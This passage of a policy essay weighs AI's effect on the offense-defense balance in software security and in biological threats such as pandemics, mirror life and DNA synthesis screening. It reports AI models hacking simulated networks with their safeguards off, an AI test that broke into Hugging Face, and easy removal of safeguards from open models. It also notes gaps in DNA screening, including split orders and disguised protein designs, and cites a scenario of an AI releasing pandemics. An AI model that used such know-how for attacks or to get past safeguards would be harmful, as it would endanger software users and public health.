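The pattern will appear if the defender can eventually cover every point and a fully covered point is safe, but these conditions do not always hold. A warship defending itself with missiles probably cannot cover every point, because its missiles sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if it fired enough to close every gap. If each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping its target, ten attacking missiles against ten defensive ones produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect that adding missiles on both sides would favor the attacker at every scale.

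### A program with 100 flaws

In a simplified version of their software model, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The expected number that only the attacker finds is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.1, for example, the attacker finds ten flaws on average, and the defender also finds one of those ten, leaving nine that only the attacker knows.

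Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts a flaw as safe once the defender has found it, but the defender may not have fixed it. If the defender leaves a share *u* of the flaws it finds unfixed, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − (1 − *u*) × *p*) flaws. The table shows the rounded results.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they leave 5% unfixed | If they leave 50% unfixed |
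|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 26 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and has no flaws left to exploit when both sides find all of them. If defenders leave 5 percent unfixed, about five flaws stay open however good the search becomes, so slow repair cancels much of the defender's gain. If they fix less than half of what they find, the defensive phase never arrives, and every improvement in the search helps the attacker.

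The average also understates the defender's difficulty. An attacker who needs only one flaw has a 63 percent chance of finding a usable one even when *p* is 0.99 and defenders fix everything they find. If *p* is 1 and each flaw has a 5 percent chance of going unfixed, the attacker's chance is over 99 percent. Some attacks need several flaws, which helps the defender. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, used four zero days.

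Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws more often than the model assumes if they use similar AI systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that greater overlap in what the two sides find favors the defender. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005, however, that repairing flaws achieved little because attackers were unlikely to rediscover the ones defenders found. The best study available to Garfinkel and Dafoe supported him, though not conclusively. AI may be making rediscovery more likely, and the companies' records of duplicate discoveries give some idea of how much more likely.

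### What AI attackers can do

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos was a step up from earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, completing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

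The AI Security Institute reported that by May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulation called Cooling Tower that no model had completed before. GPT-5.5, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the April result about a month later.

The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

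Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that one model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the other in all 11, but that a setup error gave both more access to the network than the testers intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

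The tests therefore show a rapid increase in what attackers could attempt, but they provide little evidence about whether attackers or defenders would win. Somebody had secured the network beforehand and then left it alone. A fair test of the offense-defense balance would let an equally capable AI monitor the network, repair flaws and remove intruders.

The cost has fallen along with the difficulty. Mathur reports that a successful run of Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur whose hobby is security, pointed an OpenAI model at code in which he had once found a flaw. Within two hours, the model found another flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz reported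 it and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal with the same subscription could have kept it secret.

The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer with a powerful new AI model can let defenders use it first. In the simplified model, this greatly reduces the number of flaws attackers can use. If there are 100 flaws, and defenders find and fix 90 percent while attackers find 10 percent, attackers have one usable flaw on average. If the percentages are reversed, they have 81.

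In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations responsible for important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these organizations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

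Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to slow down.

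A snapshot taken so early could not show what share the maintainers would eventually fix. But the record had barely improved by November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

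VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and these figures probably make Glasswing look worse than it is. The ledger covers Anthropic's own scanning, not the repairs partners made to their own products, and it seems to be incomplete. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. Most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so it would be wrong to say that maintainers had ignored them. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

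The ledger contains some evidence that searches overlap. VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 duplicates in November, up from two in September, and Garrity had already found 18 flaws that someone fixed before Anthropic reported them. This is encouraging for defenders if different people with AI tend to find the same flaws. But a duplicate shows only that someone else reported the flaw, not that an attacker had found it.

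### Why repair is slower than discovery

Maintainers have to check that a reported flaw is real before fixing it. When VulnCheck looked, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low in severity. Reports were much more accurate in a review of 27 projects that used several companies' models, where maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 issues they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Checking even an accurate report takes up a maintainer's time, and the time spent on false reports could have gone to real flaws.

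The backlog of unfixed flaws grows if AI speeds up discovery but not repair. If developers learn of ten flaws a week and take two weeks to fix each, about 20 known flaws are open at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 100 a week and repairs still take two weeks, about 200 are open. To keep the number at 20, developers would have to fix each flaw in less than a day and a half. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that their rate of discovery had risen more than tenfold, and Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to fix on average.

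AI can write many of the repairs. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

Defenders also have to get their repairs accepted. OpenAI's Daybreak program gives defenders access to its models, and part of it, Patch the Planet, sends repairs to open-source projects. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October Patch the Planet had made 1,995 findings in 68 projects and written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466. Maintainers have reason to be careful, because Trail of Bits, the security company that works with OpenAI on the project, examined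 more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 new faults, though none that broke a security protection.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade anyone else. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Linux, the open-source system that runs many of the world's servers, also shows hopeful signs. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, who wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports and called this "lovely if true."

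A patch protects users only after they install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to update. Haigh now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. If an attacker's AI can rediscover a flaw in an afternoon, keeping it secret for 90 days offers much less protection than it used to.

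### Organizations that cannot keep up

A bank can hire people to run the best models and act on the results, but a small hospital or a town's water company may have only one overworked technician. If 10,000 organizations use the same program and 95 percent install a patch within a day, 500 remain open to attack, and an attacker can search for them.

Cost is part of the problem. Justicz spent about $5,000 on AI to find several flaws, which is little for a technology company but a lot for a volunteer. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Exame describes the commitment as six months of subsidized access, not payments to each organization. Fernholz reports that Daybreak still has only "thousands" of participants, far fewer than the number of potential hackers.

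Subsidized AI will not help much if nobody has time to act on what it finds. Some old equipment also cannot be repaired because its maker no longer supports it. Haigh advises taking such systems offline, but an organization can do this only if it can work without them or afford to replace them.

These gaps matter more for essential services than for ordinary offices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes an experiment by the industrial security company Dragos. An OpenAI model that was given almost no information about a mock power plant found two previously unknown flaws in the plant's engineering software. The experiment took place in a laboratory, but it suggests that poorly funded utilities will face attackers with skills that used to be rare.

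### Does defense win in the end?

Buterin argues in his reply to *AI 2027* that software security strongly favors defense in the long run. An AI that finds flaws is dangerous while only attackers have it, but once everyone has one, developers can run it on every program and fix the flaws before release. They can also use AI to prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification, and isolate that code from everything else.

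Buterin expects some software flaws to remain, because people will misdescribe what they want a program to do and companies will accept lower standards where security is not critical. He thinks the systems that keep people alive can avoid both problems. He adds that if superintelligent AI could not write secure code for those systems, it would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Schneier's suggestion that developers will eventually be able to find and repair every flaw in a given program, but they warn that attackers might benefit most before then. Anthropic likewise expects its models to make software far more secure in the long run, but considers the period when flaws are found quickly and repaired slowly dangerous.

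The main objection is that a search with current AI may miss flaws that later models will find. Mozilla had already used several generations of advanced models on Firefox. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, then found another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same search tool.

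In the simplified model, each new AI enlarges the set of flaws that anyone can find. A defender who has repaired 99 of 100 discoverable flaws looks nearly safe, but if a stronger AI makes another 100 discoverable, the defender has repaired just under half of the 200. Whoever uses the stronger AI first gains the advantage, so developers would have to keep searching their software for flaws after release, with tools at least as good as the attackers'.

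Even then, Buterin's argument works best for new code. Billions of lines of old code are still in use, and AI is helping people write more code than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run prediction requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Software with no flaws would still not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor.

Defenders can respond by leaving attackers less code to search. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on an Anthropic study that checked 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but did not need to. After Anthropic reported its findings to OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to distant computers, its developers put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of users who had not yet proved their identity. If flaws were spread evenly through the code,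 outside attackers at every skill level would find a fifth fewer of them. This approach works even against flaws nobody has found yet, without anyone having to fix them one at a time.

Buterin is probably right about what careful developers could achieve for a small number of critical systems. His argument gives much less reason for confidence about how soon everyone else will achieve the same, or how much damage attackers will do in the meantime.

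### Do balances rarely change?

Another reassuring argument is that offense-defense balances rarely change. When a new technology has helped attackers, defenders have usually soon adopted it too or found a way to counter it, so its effects have largely canceled out. For example, computers spread from a few laboratories to billions of people without criminals making them unusable.

Some recent data are consistent with this. ITPro cites figures from Google's threat intelligence group showing that the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October. The number that attackers exploited rose similarly. If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed about the same, AI has so far sped up both sides without clearly favoring either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credited Anthropic with finding.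 But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic, as a defender, would normally have tried to get the flaws fixed before publication.

Harm can grow even if attackers exploit a constant share of software flaws. If they exploit one flaw in a hundred and the number of flaws doubles, they exploit twice as many, and the organizations they attack are worse off.

Giving both sides the same tool does not necessarily preserve the balance either. In the simplified model, raising both sides' chance of finding a flaw from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the number of flaws the attacker can use from 9 to 25. Raising it further to 0.99 reduces the number to about 1.

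The offense-defense balance has also shifted at times, such as the shift toward defense that Europe's leaders missed before 1914. The claim that balances rarely change is a reasonable starting point for a new, poorly understood technology. But for software in 2026, there is direct evidence that finding vulnerabilities has sped up much more than fixing them, and this evidence should count for more than the general claim.

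### The developer as gatekeeper

Restricting a powerful model to defenders requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganized its access into three tiers. CNA reports that the least restricted tier is for a small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and that Anthropic vets each member together with the US government. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in the highest level of Daybreak. It has also given cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry.

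These choices let two American companies control other countries' access to the strongest security tools. A government that the companies or the US government distrust may have to defend its hospitals with weaker ones. A company can also change the terms of access after people have come to depend on them. Justicz told Fernholz that OpenAI appeared to have made the lower level of Daybreak less useful for finding flaws.

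The screening is not always strict. Justicz joined by uploading a photograph of his driver's license. Security professionals complained to Fernholz that restrictions limit their work while criminals can use freely downloadable open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The value of a head start depends on how far those models trail the best ones.

A gatekeeper also accumulates dangerous knowledge. By November Anthropic had more than 30,000 unpublished findings. Many may be false alarms or duplicates, but a thief who stole the list could learn of real flaws before anyone fixed them. A developer or government holding such a list could also use it to attack others. Keeping the findings secret protects users during repairs, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check what the company is doing with them.

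On this reference's scale of protector power, restricted release gives a developer control of a chokepoint, but a leaky and temporary one. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If that is right, a developer could not use its head start to dominate the world for long, or protect it for long by withholding a model. A government that compelled all developers to restrict access similarly would have a much stronger chokepoint, and would be harder to replace if it abused its position.

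### How strong a protector software needs

Most of the work of protecting software can be done with AI that is only as capable as the attackers' AI. A company can fix its browser without being able to defeat anyone, and users in rival countries can install the same fix. Unlike policing easily made nuclear bombs, this still works when one country refuses to take part. That country's computers stay vulnerable, and attackers may use them against others, but everyone else still benefits from the fix.

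Governments need some power over their own citizens and companies, but it is closer to the power to enforce fire codes than to the constant surveillance of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. They could pay software maintainers, require manufacturers to support old equipment, and make utilities keep backups and practice working without their computers. These measures help people survive attacks that get through.

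A single attacker with much better AI than everyone else would be a harder case. If the attacker can find 99 of a program's 100 flaws and defenders find and fix 50, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws. With equally good AI, defenders could also find 99. Fixing all of them would leave the attacker one usable flaw, but fixing just 14 percent would leave about 85. A guardian with a decisive advantage might stop the attacker by force, but it would do little about the 85 flaws unless it also took over repairing other people's software, which would give it access to nearly every computer in the world.

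## Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than sending out a software fix, because a vaccine must be designed, tested, manufactured and injected while the disease keeps spreading. Biology is therefore the usual example of an offense-dominant field, and a severe test of the claim that humanity could neither block nor survive the worst attacks.

### Why biology seems to favor offense

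*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national AI policy, argues that attackers have the advantage for two main reasons. First, pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. The Black Death, a natural pandemic, killed roughly half of Europe's population. Second, countermeasures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure.

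Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. One case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round and 3.5 billion in the twentieth, 100 days after the start. A real outbreak would slow down sooner, as people became immune or avoided one another, but even the first COVID-19 vaccines, produced in record time, took most of a year.

The attacker's budget makes surprisingly little difference because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Starting with 1,000 infections instead of one saves the attacker about a month, whereas killing twice as many people with bombs takes roughly twice as many bombs.

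Attackers face difficulties too. They can't control who catches a contagious disease, so it may kill their own families and allies. This gives governments and most terrorists a reason to avoid such weapons, but not people who want everyone dead. Making a weapon is also hard. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from an AI model is one small step on a long path with technical, practical and motivational barriers.

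### Pushing R below 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is above 1, each round of infection is larger than the last. If R stays below 1, each round is smaller and the outbreak dies out. The expected total is then:

total cases = initial cases / (1 − R)

If an attacker infects 1,000 people and each case infects 0.8 others on average (R = 0.8), about 5,000 people catch the disease in all. If R is 0.5, about 2,000 do. When R is below 1, an attacker who wants to infect a billion people has to infect a large share of them directly, so the disease no longer has the self-sustaining spread that made it so much cheaper than bombs.

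In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that several defenses together could keep R below 1 for every existing airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Estimates of R for measles among people with no immunity usually run from 12 to 18, so the defenses would lower R to between 0.67 and 1.

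Buterin puts the overall reduction at "perhaps 10-20x," and the lower end of that range would not stop measles. The table shows R after reductions by factors of 18, 10 and 4.8. Society would get the 4.8-fold reduction if cleaner air and isolation each halved transmission and stronger immunity cut it by a factor of 1.2.

| R without defenses | R after an 18-fold reduction | R after a 10-fold reduction | R after a 4.8-fold reduction |
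|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (roughly the first strain of COVID-19) | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 12 (low estimate for measles) | 0.67 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 18 (high estimate for measles) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.75 |

Even mediocre defenses would stop a disease that spreads like early COVID-19. Defenses that leave R above 1 can still make vaccination much easier. To stop a disease with an R of 18 by vaccination alone, about 94 percent of people must be immune. If other measures have already lowered R to 1.8, about 44 percent is enough.

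### What each defense assumes

Buterin's three factors are rough guesses, and he cites no measurements for them. The case for cleaner air is the most straightforward. Ventilation dilutes airborne germs, filters remove them and ultraviolet light disables them, whatever species they belong to. In the early 1940s, classrooms near Philadelphia with ultraviolet lamps had far less measles during an epidemic than classrooms without them. Later trials in other schools were disappointing, probably in part because children also infected one another on buses and elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reducing indoor transmission could probably lower biological risk at least partially, a more cautious claim than a fourfold reduction.

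The school trials illustrate how much depends on coverage. Cleaner air can cut total transmission fourfold only if the places that have it account for at least three-quarters of infections. If they account for 90 percent, transmission in those places has to fall sixfold, and at 80 percent it has to fall sixteenfold. Equipping offices and schools would not be enough if people mostly caught the disease in homes, buses and bars.

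Isolation has to prevent two-thirds of infections to cut transmission threefold. If tests reach 80 percent of infected people, isolation must prevent about 83 percent of the infections those people would otherwise cause. They would have to learn almost at once that they were infected and then stay away from others, which many people cannot afford to do without sick pay.

Buterin points out that the common PCR test finds only genetic sequences its designers already know, so he wants machines that continuously read whatever genetic material is in the environment. Laboratories tracked new COVID-19 variants by sequencing sewage, sometimes before clinics noticed them. But spotting an unfamiliar virus among thousands of harmless microbes is harder than tracking changes in a familiar one.

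The evidence for stronger immunity is the weakest. Buterin names no existing treatment that would deliver his factor of 1.5. Without that factor, the remaining measures reduce R by a factor of 12, which leaves R for measles between 1 and 1.5.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the defenses do not all fail in the same places. Suppose R is 16, and a fifth of infections happen in crowded workplaces and shelters that have neither clean air nor effective isolation. Suppose also that each of these two defenses works well enough everywhere else to achieve Buterin's reduction across society as a whole. Together they nearly eliminate infections in the protected places but leave 3.2 new infections per case in the unprotected ones. Stronger immunity then reduces the total by a factor of 1.5, which brings R to about 2.2, whereas multiplying the factors gives 0.9. Spending a billion dollars on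 the worst-protected buildings might therefore do more good than spending it on the best-protected ones.

Buterin gives no price for his program. At a hypothetical $100 per person, equipping buildings for eight billion people would cost $800 billion, not counting electricity and maintenance. That is less than Bostrom's surveillance system would cost in one year at his hypothetical price. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because refitting 90 percent of the world's indoor space would take 18 years at 5 percent per year.

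Buterin admits that installing these defenses quickly may be unrealistic today. But he is responding to a scenario in which AI covers prairies with factories by 2030, and he argues that an AI nearly as capable could surely install lamps, filters and sensors in the same period. This is a fair reply to that scenario, but it doesn't help if a dangerous pathogen appears before AI can install the defenses.

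### Several diseases or a hidden one

In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading diseases in major cities, waits until nearly everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Cleaner air would work as well against a dozen airborne diseases as against one. Tests and vaccines would be harder to provide because laboratories would have to develop separate ones for each disease, perhaps while hospitals were already full.

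Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would reveal such an attack before it reached the whole world. Suppose monitors sequence samples from 10,000 randomly chosen people every week, and the test never misses an infection. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a disease in a given week once about one person in 3,300 carried it. That is a small share of the world's population, but it amounts to about 2.4 million infected people, and analysts would still have to recognize that a microbe causing no visible symptoms was dangerous.

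A slowly spreading disease gives defenders more time to act after they find it. If each infected person infects three others on average, going from 2.4 million new infections per round to 2.4 billion takes about a month when each round lasts five days, and about six months when each lasts 30 days. But many diseases do not spread through the air. HIV, which no ventilation system would have slowed, spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

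Buterin argues that a good chance of partial failure could deter a superintelligent AI from starting a biological war if it already holds a powerful position and has much to lose. He does not claim that people would come through such a war unharmed. The same chance of partial failure would be unlikely to deter a doomsday cult, which might see killing a tenth of humanity as progress toward its goal.

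### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists fear immune systems could fail to detect mirror organisms because they might not recognize their molecules. If such organisms got out, they might cause dangerous infections or spread as invasive species and disrupt ecosystems.

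Nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce. Researchers have made mirror proteins, mirror DNA and parts of a cell's machinery, and scientists estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. AI could shorten that time, although current models predict mirror components poorly because they have few examples to learn from.

In December 2024, scientists called for a moratorium on mirror-life research until they understand the risks better and have proper safeguards in place. However, individual mirror molecules could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, but making them may give researchers some of the skills and parts needed to make a mirror organism that can.

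Buterin says his arguments about disease do not cover mirror life. He thinks it could not give an attacker a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how people could defend against it, but he does not describe the defense. Some of his proposals should still help. Filters trap particles whichever way their molecules twist, and ultraviolet light should damage both mirror and ordinary DNA. But immune defenses might fail, and standard sequencing machines rely on natural enzymes that probably could not read mirror DNA. If mirror bacteria could live in soil or water, people could also catch them without meeting an infected person, so lowering R would not end the danger.

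Mirror life is the closest real case to the mapping of dangerous inventions that Ćirković recommends. Scientists identified it as a possible black ball decades before anyone could create it, and they could warn the world without giving anyone a usable weapon because the work is still so hard. While only a few dozen advanced laboratories could attempt it, funding agencies, universities and governments can enforce a moratorium without any of them dominating the others. They should probably settle the rules soon, because a ban might be impossible to enforce once better tools let a million people try.

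### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Tests outside the lab suggest that AI could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. In one study that Chan and colleagues review, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues cite another study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

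Laboratory evidence that AI would help attackers is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

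So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. People with AI got further on average. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could carry out a whole project alone.

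A later review of the participants' notebooks weakens the most reassuring interpretation, that practical skill is a barrier AI cannot remove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task in which only 12 of the people with AI succeeded. The original records suggested that 56 of them had chosen the right materials, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to explain most of the failures. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The others had often gone wrong because the AI gave them bad advice. Of the 29, 41 percent succeeded. They may have been more careful than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone to that level. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

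In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and Google DeepMind added protections after a model triggered an early warning. The companies took these precautions without proof that the models had crossed a dangerous threshold.

The tests published since then leave the main question open. The developer Reflection had novices plan a hypothetical project with either its Beam model or a rival model, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was too small to be statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes newer OpenAI tests in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent computational methods and run a simulated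 laboratory. These tests measure skills that would be useful to a trained scientist, and none involves a novice working in a laboratory. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would be far more informative.

Guerra's team found that openly released models were nearly as capable as the best models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Specialized biological tools have even less protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Because these safeguards are so weak or absent, it is important to control something physical that an attacker would need.

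### DNA synthesis as a chokepoint

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because it is where a computer design becomes a physical molecule. The company can check who the customer is and whether the order resembles part of a dangerous organism.

For years companies screened orders voluntarily. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls for the government to regulate his industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it can win customers from those that don't. One careless company can also undo the others' work, because a determined attacker can look for it.

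On 5 November 2026 the United States made screening compulsory for federally funded purchases of synthetic DNA. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose experiment on an open AI model Nielsen cites, welcomed the policy but noted that it does not cover researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it does not cover machines already in use or other ways of altering an organism. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap for private buyers by passing legislation that has already been drafted.

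AI is also making screening harder. Most systems compare an order with a list of known dangers, but AI can design proteins that keep a harmful function while looking unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which existing screening tools failed to catch such designs reliably. The researchers told the companies privately, and revised tools did much better. This is encouraging, but it also illustrates correlated failure, because companies that use the same method can all miss the same order. An American standard was due to switch on 13 October from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

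Customers could also hide a suspicious purchase by splitting it among suppliers. Companies could prevent this by sharing warnings, but that would create a central record of sensitive research that a government or thief might misuse. Chan and colleagues point to SecureDNA as a partial remedy, since it checks orders against a list of hazards without revealing either the order or the list. Whoever maintains the list could still obstruct a rival's legitimate research by adding harmless sequences to it, so outside scientists would need a way to challenge refusals.

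Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids does not require a world government. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. A country with a large market can therefore impose a standard abroad without a treaty or a threat of force. This works less well on suppliers that sell only at home or governments that want secret weapons programs. Benchtop synthesis machines are a longer-term problem because their owners may never need to order from a company. Regulators would have to require manufacturers to build screening into the machines, and persuade or pay owners to replace old ones.

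### How strong a biological protector needs to be

Countries at parity can take most of the measures needed to block and survive pandemics. Each can clean its air, monitor its sewage for pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. As with software, a country that protects itself gets most of the benefit even if its neighbors do nothing, provided it keeps R below 1 at home. If travelers bring in 1,000 infections and R is 0.8, the country has about 5,000 cases in total rather than an epidemic. Poor countries would need help paying for these defenses, but other countries could provide it without conquering them.

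DNA screening requires more power, because one lax supplier can endanger everyone. Controlling the suppliers and machine makers is enough as long as attackers depend on a few of them. The countries that host these companies can share that control under common rules. A coalition could cut off a small country that refused to join, but inspection and deterrence are more realistic against a great power's secret laboratories.

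The case for a stronger protector depends on timing. If AI and cheap machines let millions of people make a pandemic weapon before governments have improved air filtration in their buildings, there will be no chokepoint left to control, and surveillance will be almost the only defense. A protector with a decisive advantage could then impose inspections on every country, including the great powers. But it could not cure an infection that nobody had noticed, and it would still need the filters, tests and vaccines that weaker governments could have started deploying years earlier.

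## One aligned superintelligence as guardian

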